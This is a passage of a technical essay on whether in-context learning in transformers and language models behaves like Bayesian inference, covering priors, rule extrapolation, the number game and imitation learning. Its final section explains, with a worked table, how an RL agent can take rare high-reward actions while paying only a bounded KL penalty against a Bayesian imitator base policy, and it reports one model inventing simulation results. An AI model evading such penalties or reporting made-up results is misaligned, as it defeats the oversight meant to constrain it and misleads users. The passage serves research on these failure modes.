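Training sets the matrix A. With many examples, the average in square brackets approaches the true vector w, so the prediction approaches x·Aw. Suppose each training vector comes from one of two perpendicular subspaces, each with r dimensions. The same matrix has to work for both, so training makes A leave vectors in either subspace unchanged. Because A is linear, it also leaves sums of vectors from the two subspaces unchanged, although no training vector was such a sum.

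An exact learner would assign zero probability to tasks outside the two subspaces. If the true task vector were halfway between them, the learner would settle on a vector in one subspace and miss half of the true vector's squared length. Linear attention avoids this error because it can't represent the choice between the two subspaces.

However, with r = 5 and noise of variance 0.25, the theorem requires at least 104 examples to guarantee an excess error below 0.5, about a tenth of a typical vector's squared length. When the training vectors come from only one subspace, the matrix removes everything outside it, so the error grows with the angle between the training and test subspaces.

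Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2-style transformers trained on cosine waves. A network trained on waves of one frequency got worse as the test curves moved away from that frequency. A network trained on three frequencies, one at a time, predicted mixtures of all three almost perfectly. Yadlowsky and colleagues, by contrast, found that predictions were erratic for sums of lines and waves. The frequencies in their experiment were unknown, so the curves were not combinations of a few fixed shapes.

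But linearity does not explain the threshold at 120°. A linear map that is accurate for a vector at the pole is also accurate for the opposite vector, so linear attention trained on a very small region should do well near 175°. Goddard and colleagues' transformers failed there, so the networks trained on small regions were doing something more specialised.

More varied training doesn't always help either. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact error formula for a version of linear attention with many dimensions. In their model, the pretraining tasks vary more in some directions than in others, and the formula measures how well those directions match the test tasks. Adding distinct pretraining tasks steadily reduces the error when the match is good, but can increase it when the test tasks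 lie in directions that vary little in pretraining. The formula also implies that training on the test distribution is not always best. Linear attention trained on limited data can benefit from a mismatch between pretraining and test tasks, which an ideal learner could not.

Other work finds behaviour closer to that of the exact posterior. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a GPT-2 model trained on mathematical functions tended to respond to unfamiliar ones by using whichever pretraining function gave a low error in that context. Goddard and colleagues saw roughly the same behaviour with small training regions.

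### What a wider prior costs

A prior that covers the whole sphere would give an exact learner the benefit of the larger regions, but the learner would be slower to learn tasks from the smaller region. Before any examples, an exact learner with a 15° region already has an expected squared error of about 0.055, because all its permitted vectors are close together. Under the whole-sphere prior, the error starts at 1. With noise of variance 0.25, ordinary least squares, which doesn't use the prior, needs about 56 examples to reach 0.055.

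The trained networks showed the same trade-off. With few examples, networks trained on regions of up to about 90° predicted tasks from their region better than least squares did. With many noise-free examples, the network trained on 15° did worse than least squares. Networks trained on regions beyond the threshold performed much like least squares, except that their error did not fall exactly to zero after ten examples.

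A prior can also extend everywhere while giving distant tasks very little density. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* calculates how quickly an exact learner can identify such a task. For a true task θ\* with prior density π(θ\*), after T observations, the average distance between the posterior's tasks and the true one is at most

[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] × log[1/π(θ\*)]/T,

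plus terms of order (log T)/T that hardly depend on the prior. Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how the theorem measures distance. The prior matters through log[1/π(θ\*)], so its tails make a large difference. The next table gives this quantity in nats for a one-dimensional task under two priors with the same variance, a normal distribution and a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

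| Distance from the centre, in standard deviations | Normal prior | Student's t prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

At ten standard deviations, the learner with the normal prior may need about five times as many observations to reach the same accuracy, according to the bound. If the density at θ\* is zero, a more general version of the theorem shows that the error doesn't vanish.

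A second theorem guarantees that the gap between a network's training loss and its loss on new tasks shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of training tasks. The guarantee is weaker when the prior has heavy tails or when each observation depends strongly on earlier ones. Heavy tails weaken it because extreme tasks are rare, so a small sample of tasks represents them poorly.

The paper tested both predictions on transformers. In linear regression with an unlimited supply of tasks, light-tailed priors gave the lowest errors on slightly shifted tasks and heavy-tailed priors on greatly shifted ones. With few pretraining tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage. Heavy-tailed priors also helped with large shifts when the transformer had to predict a random process that keeps returning to an average value. In another experiment, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled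 the error on unshifted tasks when observations had long-lasting dependence, but had almost no effect when the dependence was weaker.

The first theorem is about the exact learner, and the paper assumes that a powerful, well-trained transformer will come close to it. Goddard and colleagues' networks did not do so on tasks outside the prior's support. The theorem is correct that the exact learner's error will not vanish on those tasks, but the networks' error nearly did.

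### A prior that works for every test distribution

Some theorists use priors that include every computable hypothesis, but a much smaller prior can be enough for a specific problem. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies the classic problem of estimating many rates at once. For example, an insurer might know how many claims each of n drivers made last year and want to estimate each driver's underlying claim rate. Each count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is that driver's rate, and the rates come from an unknown distribution G₀ and lie between zero and a known maximum A.

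If the insurer knew G₀, Bayes' rule would give the best estimate for each driver. Cannella and colleagues call the extra squared error from not knowing G₀ the regret. They looked for a prior over possible distributions that would keep the regret small whatever G₀ was.

Their prior is simple to sample from. It picks k possible rates uniformly between zero and A, gives them random weights that sum to one, and draws every driver's rate from this short list. The number k grows slightly more slowly than log n. Under this prior, the exact Bayesian estimate has a regret of at most

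C log³n / [n(log log n)²]

for every G₀ between zero and A, where C depends on A and on a constant in the choice of k. No method can do better in the worst case by more than about a factor of log n.

This prior leaves out most possible distributions G₀, including every continuous one. The estimates still converge on the best possible estimates because a short list of rates can produce almost the same distribution of counts as a continuous G₀. The proof requires enough prior probability near every possible distribution of counts, which Cannella and colleagues call "thickness". By contrast, the two-coin prior has no latent whose predictions are close to a fair coin's, and the prior on a region of the sphere has nothing near a vector at the opposite pole.

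The guarantee covers only rates up to A. For G₀ with a long but rapidly shrinking tail, the researchers extend the proof by letting the range of possible rates grow with log n. Training could also require a lot of compute, because the number of simulated datasets they show to be sufficient grows faster than any power of n.

A transformer was trained on datasets of 512 counts, each with ten possible rates up to 50. On two other families of test distributions, it had lower regret than a strong standard method that first estimates G₀ from the data. Longer datasets reduced its regret further, but the improvement eventually levelled off.

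The levelling off comes from the network's architecture. Like the network that could not count identical coin tosses, this transformer has no information about position. Cannella and colleagues model its estimate for one driver as depending only on that driver's count and the proportions of all the counts. If it receives 2,048 counts after training on 512, it processes the proportions as if they came from 512. In effect, it uses a tempered posterior with a power of 512/2,048, or one quarter. On simpler priors for which the researchers could compute the exact answer, the network's output was closest to the tempered posterior whose power was about the training length divided by the test length.

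### Why the usual error split fails for excluded tasks

Wakayama and Suzuki's split of a network's error into a Bayes gap and a posterior variance can seem to rule out what Goddard and colleagues observed. If the second part is irreducible, how can a network do better than the exact posterior? The answer lies in the algebra behind the split. Let f be the true output without noise, B the Bayesian prediction and M the network's prediction. Then

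E[(M − f)²] = E[(M − B)²] + E[(B − f)²] + 2E[(M − B)(B − f)].

When tasks come from the prior, B is the average of f given the prompt, so the last term is zero, leaving only the two parts of the split. For a task outside the prior, B can be wrong in a consistent direction and the last term can be negative. For example, with a region of 120°, a true task at 175° and a network that predicts perfectly, the first two terms are each 0.85 and the last is −1.7 in the limit of many examples. The total is zero because the network differs from the Bayesian prediction in the direction that corrects B's error.

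Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem on distribution shift allows the inputs to change but holds the distribution of tasks fixed, so it does not apply to this case. Another of their theorems concerns pretraining on a mixture of task types, such as linear and nonlinear regression. If the mixture includes the true type and certain other conditions hold, the extra error from not knowing the type falls exponentially with the number of examples. The remaining error is at most that of the best method for the hardest task of that type. In an experiment with two types, their transformer quickly approached the performance of an exact learner given the type.

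Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, do allow the distribution of tasks to change. If π is the pretraining distribution and μ the test distribution, they prove that a network's excess error under μ is at most

4R√{[χ²(μ,π) + 1] × ε} + 2 × (the Bayesian prediction's own error under μ).

Here R is an upper limit on the size of the noiseless outputs, and ε is how much the network's average squared error on pretraining tasks exceeds the exact predictor's. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much more often μ produces some tasks than π does. If χ² is finite, enough pretraining can make the first term as small as desired. In the paper's regression problems, the exact posterior learns easy, smooth functions faster than hard ones, and no method could learn at a faster rate, even if it knew μ.

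If μ includes tasks outside the support of π, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no information. The bound can also be very loose when μ lies inside the support. Suppose π is uniform on the whole sphere and μ covers only the last five degrees around the opposite pole. This region makes up about four parts in 100 billion of the sphere, so the factor χ² + 1 is about 26 billion. Goddard and colleagues trained a network on about 7.4 million vectors from the whole sphere, almost certainly none of them from this region, and it predicted as well there as anywhere else. The theorem also requires bounded outputs, which normally distributed inputs do not give.

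### Is it enough to infer the right latent?

To predict accurately, a learner must infer the latent from the examples and then apply it to the query. Transformers could skip the first step by comparing the query directly with each example, and some researchers suspect that such shortcuts explain their failures on unfamiliar data. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues tested this idea in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) by changing the architecture. One part of their modified network compresses the examples into a short list of numbers, and another predicts from that list and the query. The second part never sees the examples, so the list has to contain whatever the network has learned about the task.

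The researchers compared these networks with standard transformers of the same size on regression, classification and several reasoning problems. For regression and classification, the test queries came from a distribution with three times the training standard deviation. About a third of their values lie more than three training standard deviations from the centre, compared with 0.3% in training. For the reasoning problems, the test latents were new combinations of parts seen in training, such as sets of genes that had not been disabled together.

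The modified networks were no better overall. On regression, every network did much worse on the distant queries, though the standard transformers' performance dropped slightly less. On classification and the reasoning problems, both kinds of network still did fairly well.

The modified networks had still found the right latents in most cases. A linear calculation could recover the latent from the compressed list, and altering the list to represent a different latent usually changed the predictions as it should. Adding a training penalty for wrong latents brought only small gains on one reasoning problem. But replacing the network's learned prediction step with the true formula greatly improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. For linear regression, this means multiplying the inferred coefficients by the query instead of training a network to combine them.

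This failure differs from the one at the edge of Goddard and colleagues' regions. In Mittal and colleagues' regression tests, the latents came from the training distribution and only the queries were unusual. An exact Bayesian learner would have had no special difficulty with them, because its formula for the output applies to every query. The trained network had learned that formula only over the range of queries in its training data.

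Supplying the true formula did not help when the latent was too hard to infer. In nonlinear regression, where the latent was all the weights of another neural network, the modified network with the true formula performed poorly. Mittal and colleagues suggest methods that predict without recovering all those weights may be more robust on this task.

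## Language models and rules that reach beyond their examples

Mittal and colleagues' networks often found the right latent but failed to apply it to unfamiliar queries. A language model can also receive a prompt that no latent in its training distribution could have produced. Researchers study this case with small artificial languages because they can write down every rule in them.

### Prompts that break a rule

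Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, studied languages that combine two rules. In one language, every string has as many a's as b's, and every a comes before any b, as in ab, aabb and aaabbb. If a prompt begins bbaab, no continuation can repair the order, but one more a would make the numbers equal. A model that adds this a and then stops follows the first rule even though the prompt broke the second. Mészáros and colleagues call this rule extrapolation.

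An exact Bayesian learner for this language has to infer only one latent variable, the number n of a's. After the prompt aab, only n = 2 fits, so the learner is certain that the string continues with one b and ends. After bbaab, the likelihood is zero for every n, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, as it did for the seed that germinated in frozen soil.

A neural network still makes a forecast, because it computes a distribution over the next symbol for any prompt. It assigns a whole string the probability

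p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) p(x₃|x₁,x₂) …

Every valid string starts with a, so a perfect model gives b a probability of zero as the first symbol, and its predictions after an initial b have no effect on the training loss. After that b, one model could balance the letters, another could stop at once, and a third could write b's forever, all with the same training loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) use this kind of ambiguity in *Position* to argue that good performance on data like the training data cannot explain some of the useful qualities of large language models.

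### How five architectures completed the prompts

Mészáros and colleagues trained five kinds of network on six languages. The LSTM, an older design, reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. The xLSTM is a recent extension of it. Mamba also carries information forward from symbol to symbol, whereas a transformer can look back at the whole prompt. The table gives the percentage of completions that followed the unbroken rule. It omits the fifth network, a linear model, which could not learn the languages. Chance is the score of a model that picks every symbol at random.

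| Rule to keep | Rule the prompt breaks | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | a's before b's | 15 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
| Square brackets paired and nested | Round brackets paired and nested | 13 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
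| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | Alphabetical order | 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Square brackets paired | Round brackets paired | 13 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

The transformer had the best score on three languages and the worst on two. Those two require telling odd counts from even ones, which is difficult for transformers. It also did badly on ordinary prompts in those languages, so the broken rule was not the main cause of its poor scores.

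The language of equal a's and b's gives the cleanest comparison. All four networks in the table followed both rules on every ordinary prompt, with test losses between 0.019 and 0.022. But their scores on broken prompts ranged from 30% to 66%, and the transformer scored highest despite having the highest loss. Scores also varied between training runs of the same architecture, with a standard deviation over five runs of 16 percentage points for the transformer and 25 for the xLSTM. Networks that make the same predictions on their training inputs can make different ones elsewhere, as Müller and colleagues' 100 small networks did between two training points.

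The scores are somewhat generous because the researchers reported the highest accuracies and evaluated only completions in which the model ended the string. They also ran a small pilot in which people saw three valid strings from a language and then completed five broken prompts. People beat chance on both languages tested, but the LSTM did better on one and the transformer on the other.

### Less collapse than exact inference

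In the note *A Research Question*, Huszár asked what a transformer trained on two biased coins would do with tosses of a fair one. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, including Huszár, ran small experiments on this kind of question for the 2025 workshop paper *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*. They found that transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single component of the training mixture.

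Ujváry and colleagues compare this behaviour to a tempered posterior, which can also help when the prior excludes the truth. Müller and colleagues' transformer also kept predicting a sloped wave after the exact posterior had dropped the slope. But when Feder and Urbanke scrambled the code that linked symbols to pairs of values, their transformer did as badly as the exact predictor.

Tempering does not as easily explain the other finding, that the transformers combined familiar rules in new ways even for prompts that left the posterior undefined. A tempered posterior is undefined for the same prompts, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a related workshop paper, suggests that transformers learn general algorithms instead of only fitting the training mixture.

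### Could a richer prior explain the completions?

Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference "using only the training data" can explain this behaviour. Given that qualification, a Bayesian might reply that the architecture and training process supply a richer prior that includes strings missing from the training data. Raventós and colleagues' regression results allow a similar reply, since ridge regression is exact inference under a Gaussian prior.

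Mészáros and colleagues propose such a prior themselves. They adapt Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computable explanation and favours those with short programs. In their version, each program specifies a forecast for every possible prompt, including impossible ones. If D is the training data, the forecast is

p(next symbol | prompt, D) = Σ p(program | D) × p(next symbol | prompt, program).

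A program whose shortest description has K bits has a prior weight of 2^(−K). The training data update these weights. The prompt is a query and does not update them, so the forecast never involves dividing by the prompt's probability and is always defined.

This solves the division by zero, but data still can't distinguish two programs that agree on every valid string and differ after bbaab, as with seed strains A and B. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast for a prompt like bbaab depends on the prior even with unlimited data. Nobody can compute the forecast exactly, because K is uncomputable.

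They found some evidence that transformers prefer simple rules. A transformer trained on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's first gave most of its probability to strings with all the a's before the b's, then narrowed this set to strings with equal numbers of each. They consider the order rule the simpler of the two. But the broken prompts test the equal-numbers rule, which the transformer learned later, so learning the order rule first does not directly explain the extrapolation. They describe this part of their argument as informal.

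A small example shows how much depends on the choice of a richer prior. Suppose all strings have six letters, so the only valid one is aaabbb, and suppose that one string in a thousand is an error. Under one hypothesis, an error is a random arrangement of three a's and three b's, of which there are 20. Under another, it is any of the 64 possible strings. The prompt bbaab now has positive probability, and Bayes' rule gives these forecasts before any training:

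| Prior odds, balanced errors to unrestricted errors | Probability that the next letter is a |
|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 97% |
| 1 to 1 | 81% |
| 1 to 10 | 57% |

Training on valid strings does little to distinguish the two hypotheses. They give aaabbb almost the same probability, so it would take about 67,000 copies to shift the odds by a factor of ten, or about 67 million if errors were one in a million. A learner could keep the equal-numbers rule or largely ignore it, depending on its assumptions about errors it has never seen.

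If any distribution over strings counts as a prior, a suitable one always exists. A language model's output layer normally gives every symbol at least a tiny positive probability, so multiplying the model's successive forecasts gives a distribution over all strings, including those that begin bbaab. Conditioning that distribution on the prompt returns exactly the completion probabilities the model already had. This would be true of any model, whether it balanced the letters or wrote b's forever. The richer-prior reply therefore explains the model's behaviour only if the prior is specified in advance, or at least restricted enough that the behaviour could contradict it.

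### A test that covers many priors at once

One useful restriction is that the observations are independent once the latent is known, like tosses of a coin with a given bias. Their order then does not affect their joint probability. By de Finetti's theorem, the converse also holds under mild conditions, so a forecaster that gives every ordering of the observations the same probability makes the same forecasts as an exact Bayesian with some prior.

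*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a consequence of this theorem, the martingale property, to test language models without knowing their priors. If a Bayesian model generates the next observation itself, adds it to the prompt and forecasts again, its forecast must stay the same on average.

Suppose a learner with a uniform prior over coin biases has seen two heads in three tosses. It forecasts heads with probability 0.6. If it generates a head, its forecast rises to 0.667, and if it generates a tail, its forecast falls to 0.5. The average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. A model that gave too much weight to the latest toss might instead forecast 0.8 after a head and 0.5 after a tail, for an average of 0.68, so it would become more confident of heads on average without seeing another real toss.

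Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the property, its prediction for a patient can depend on the order in which it fills in the other results.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three kinds of artificial data. The models' forecasts satisfied the martingale property over short generated sequences but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way a Bayesian learner's would. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

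The result is strong evidence against every prior that treats the observations as independent given the latent. It does not rule out priors in which order matters, such as the one Xie and colleagues use, where a hidden state changes from word to word. An exact learner that gives some probability to alternating tosses could see head, tail, head, tail, head and predict a tail, then a head. Its forecasts for the next two tosses differ, so it violates the martingale property while following Bayes' rule. Written text contains many such patterns, so a model trained on text may reasonably predict them in a list of tosses.

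*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, by Gupta, Corona and colleagues, reached a more favourable conclusion using biased coins. Language models often started with biased expectations but broadly followed Bayesian updates once they saw tosses. Gupta and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to poor priors. Tosses in the prompt also influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a model can broadly follow Bayesian updates on observed tosses and still drift over long sequences that it generates itself.

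### Why four numbers can single out a rule

The latent for a coin is a single number, but many everyday inferences involve choosing among rules. Psychologists study such inferences with the number game. A participant sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept, then judges which other numbers belong to it.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. They fit "even numbers" and also "powers of two", but most people would find it a strange coincidence if someone picked only powers of two at random from the even numbers. If each example is a random draw from the concept, a concept with |h| members gives each example a probability of 1/|h|. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two from 2 to 64. The likelihood ratio in favour of powers of two is therefore

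(1/6)⁴ / (1/50)⁴ = (50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800.

This preference for smaller concepts is called the size principle. One example favours powers of two over even numbers by a likelihood ratio of only 8.3, two examples by 69 and three by about 580. A learner who initially thought even numbers 100 times as likely as powers of two would favour powers of two by 48 to 1 after all four examples.

The size principle also needs a prior to stop it from favouring concepts that are too narrow. The concept "powers of two except 32" has only five members, so it makes the same examples about twice as likely as the concept of all six powers of two does. A concept containing just the four examples makes them five times as likely. The learner can predict that 32 belongs only if the prior gives these narrower concepts low probability.

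The teaching page *The Number Game & the Size Principle* describes the posterior predictive in the number game as a vote among concepts, each weighted by its posterior probability. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model of this kind, whose concepts include mathematical rules, such as primes and multiples, and every interval between 1 and 100, such as 20 to 30.

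The calculation also depends on how the examples were chosen. If the questioner picks numbers without looking at the concept and then reports whether each one belongs, four reports of "yes" have probability one under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 4,800. A learner who wrongly assumed random draws from the concept would be far too confident, even with correct arithmetic. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) notes that a neural network trained to imitate a Bayesian model can learn the right sampling assumption from its training examples.

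Researchers need to know whether a language model can recognise the rules before they test whether it follows the size principle. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) includes number and city versions of the game, and measures the models' knowledge of each hypothesis separately. A model that could not identify powers of two would show no preference for them, even if it updated correctly on the examples.

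### Why three odd numbers leave 41 in doubt

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, report a number-game example on which people and recent models disagree. Given the numbers 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 were each asked ten times and always said yes, reasoning that all the numbers were odd. Wu and colleagues explain that people hedge between odd numbers and numbers in the teens and thirties, while the models commit to the first compact rule that fits.

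A simple Bayesian model would agree with the language models. If half the prior goes to "odd numbers" and the other half is spread evenly over all 5,050 intervals from 1 to 100, with the size principle as the likelihood, odd numbers have a posterior of about 85%. Most of the remaining weight is on intervals that include 41, so the probability that 41 belongs to the concept is about 98%. With intervals alone, it would still be 86%, because many intervals that contain 15 and 39 are long. To agree with the people in the experiment, a learner would need a prior that favours concepts ending near 39, or concepts with gaps, such as the teens and thirties together.

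The question's wording may also have contributed. The task described the numbers as outputs of an unknown program and asked whether 41 was likely to be generated next. Some people may have taken this literally and judged 41 unlikely. Even a program that picks odd numbers at random has only a 2% chance of generating 41 next, because there are 50 to choose from.

Wu and colleagues chose this example from the trials with the largest disagreements and describe it as illustrative. Their wider comparison covered 50 models and 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning. On text experiments, the best model's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% when one group of participants was used to predict another. Repeated answers from the same model also varied less than answers from different people, at 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini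 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A model whose answers vary little may still be taking other hypotheses into account. A learner that gives 41 a probability of 60% and one that gives it 98% would both answer yes every time if they always reported the likelier answer. Testing whether a model averages over hypotheses therefore requires its probabilities as well as its choices.

### Updating a prior stated in the prompt

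Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared language models' probabilities with exact Bayesian answers. They first checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. Probabilities of 60% for one outcome and 50% for the only alternative are inconsistent, because someone betting at those odds would pay 1.10 for two bets that together return exactly 1. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the models made such errors in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

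The main test used invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt listed the prior probability of each class, the rules that linked classes to measurements, and the results so far. The model had to choose experiments and give the posterior after each one. The names and numbers were new in each world, so models could not rely on remembered facts.

When five open-weight models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, their answers were far from the exact posterior after only a few experiments. The probability they gave to the correct class ended more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent choosing its own experiments. Three of the models had a reasoning mode and came very close to the exact posterior when they used it. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining mistakes were mostly in arithmetic.

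A harder version had rules for which no exact formula exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified simulation as the method needed, but it couldn't run one and reported made-up results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and performed as well as the Bayesian agent.

These results concern deliberate calculation, whereas Xie and colleagues tried to explain how a model infers a concept from examples as it predicts each word. The prior also always included the truth, because each of the eight protein classes was the correct answer in turn. If the prompt had described Müller and colleagues' two biased coins and listed 100 tosses of a fair coin, half of them heads, the correct posterior would have led to a forecast of 60% heads, so a model could score perfectly on the calculation and still predict poorly.

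In a second task, the models played Twenty Questions about animals. Filbry and colleagues computed the reference posterior from equal prior probabilities and each model's own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal, so the comparison measures consistency, not accuracy. Reasoning again helped, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The list of candidate animals changed during the game. Bayes' rule can't raise a hypothesis from zero probability, so adding a new animal to the list is useful but isn't a Bayesian update.

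### The prior nobody can see

Without a stated prior, a model's answers are much harder to interpret. Suppose a model is given 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples and still favours even numbers over powers of two. It might be doing exact Bayesian inference with a prior that favours even numbers by more than 4,800 to 1. It might be treating the numbers as if the questioner had picked them without regard to the rule, in which case the examples favour neither rule. Or it might not be updating by Bayes' rule.

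Adding examples one at a time can narrow the possibilities, because the prior doesn't affect the ratio of the odds after an example to the odds before it. Under the size principle, each new power of two should multiply the odds by 8.3. If the questioner picked the numbers independently of the rule, the odds should not change. A change between these two would be harder to interpret, because a learner could be unsure how the questioner chose the examples and update its beliefs about that too.

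Wei (2025) treats what prior a network has internalised as a research question, even for small transformers trained on known tasks. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths adapted a method from research on people in which each inference provides the data for the next. For a coin, the model would guess the bias from some tosses, the researchers would simulate new tosses with that bias, and the model would guess again from those.

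This chain preserves the prior if the learner draws each guess at random from the exact posterior. When a bias drawn from the prior produces the tosses, a new bias drawn from the posterior given those tosses also follows the prior. Under mild conditions, the distribution of guesses therefore converges to the prior wherever the chain starts. A learner that always gives its single best guess, or that updates in some other way, can produce a different distribution. The method recovers a prior only from a model that already updates by Bayes' rule, so it can't also test whether the model does so.

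## A Bayesian imitator in situations its teacher never faced

The learner in the coin example failed because its prior left out the fair coin. Solomonoff's method of prediction, which Mészáros and colleagues adapted for broken prompts, solves this problem by starting from a prior that leaves out nothing a computer could calculate. But a difficulty remains when a model learns to imitate a trusted person (the demonstrator) and then encounters a situation the demonstrator never faced.

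### A prior over every computable hypothesis

Each hypothesis ν is a program that forecasts the next symbol in a sequence. As in the previous section, its weight is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest program. Solomonoff's mixture averages the hypotheses' probabilities using these weights:

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x₁…xₙ).

The programs are written in a language where no program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most one.

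If the true process μ is computable, it has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so the first section's bound on total excess loss becomes

ln[μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ)] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* bases all its error estimates on an inequality of this form. The average of the left side over sequences from μ is a KL divergence, which equals the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Therefore

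Σₜ E[KL(μ(next symbol | history) ‖ ξ(next symbol | history))] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total expected divergence is at most 693 nats, however long the sequence is. The expected number of steps with a divergence above 0.1 nats is therefore at most 6,931. For a deterministic sequence, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the same limit for the total probability that the mixture fails to assign to the correct next symbols.

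A very short program can describe a fair coin, so the mixture's forecasts for its flips converge to 0.5. No computer can calculate the mixture exactly, but suppose for now that one could.

### The bound covers only histories that the truth produces

The expectation in the bound is over histories generated by μ. For an imitator, these are histories in which the demonstrator chose every action. The bound gives no information about histories the demonstrator could never produce, and very little about histories the demonstrator would rarely produce.

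Suppose an event E has a one in a million chance of happening, and the demonstrator would certainly press a button if it did. An imitator that gives the button a probability of only one half has a divergence of 0.69 nats after E. But this adds only 0.0000007 nats to the expected total, so the imitator can easily satisfy the bound even if it predicts the demonstrator poorly after E.

A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins has the same restriction. Suppose that forecaster Q is absolutely continuous with respect to forecaster P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with probability one under Q, their forecasts for the entire future become nearly identical as both see more data. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for this. The condition holds when P is Solomonoff's mixture and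 Q is any computable true distribution. But the forecasts converge only along histories drawn from Q, and two forecasters can agree closely on the whole future while disagreeing completely about what would follow a very unlikely event.

*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on the usual Bayesian reading, the theorem describes only what one forecaster believes will happen to the two sets of forecasts, not what will actually happen.

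### How a small probability becomes a cheap option

These gaps matter when another system relies on the imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The reward rarely captures everything its designers want, so very bad behaviour can earn very high rewards. Developers, including those of language models, therefore often penalise the agent for departing from a "base policy", a model that predicts how people would act.

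The penalty is the KL divergence from the agent to the base policy, KL(agent‖base), so it is infinite if the agent takes an action to which the base policy gives probability zero. However, training an imitator reduces a different quantity, KL(demonstrator‖imitator). Suppose the demonstrator never takes some action, and both the imitator and the agent take it 1% of the time. Then KL(demonstrator‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats and the agent's penalty is zero, but KL(agent‖demonstrator) is infinite.

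A Bayesian imitator has to leave some probability on actions that the demonstrator would never take. For any hypothesis ν about the demonstrator, there is another that makes the same predictions until event E and then predicts a different action, u. If this switch adds 20 bits to the program, the variant's prior weight is 2^(−20) times that of ν, or about one millionth. Because the two agree until E, no amount of data from before E changes their odds. Every hypothesis has such a variant, so the variants together hold at least 2^(−20) of the posterior when E happens.

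The imitator therefore assigns any sequence of actions after E at least 2^(−20) times the probability that u assigns it. For an agent that follows u, the total penalty is at most 20 ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats. In the next table, u is a fixed series of odd actions, and every other hypothesis assigns each of these actions probability 1/4.

| Odd actions taken since E | Posterior of the switching hypotheses | Penalty for the next odd action (nats) | Total penalty so far (nats) |
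|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 1.38 | 6.93 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 13.17 |
| 15 | 0.999 | 0.0007 | 13.86 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0 | 13.86 |

The imitator updates on the agent's actions as if the demonstrator had taken them. After about 15 unusual actions, it predicts more of them, so the agent can continue with almost no penalty.

Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem of this form in which u is a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The extra program length is the sum of four terms:

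- K(E), the length of a program that recognises the event
- K(U), the length of a program that computes the reward
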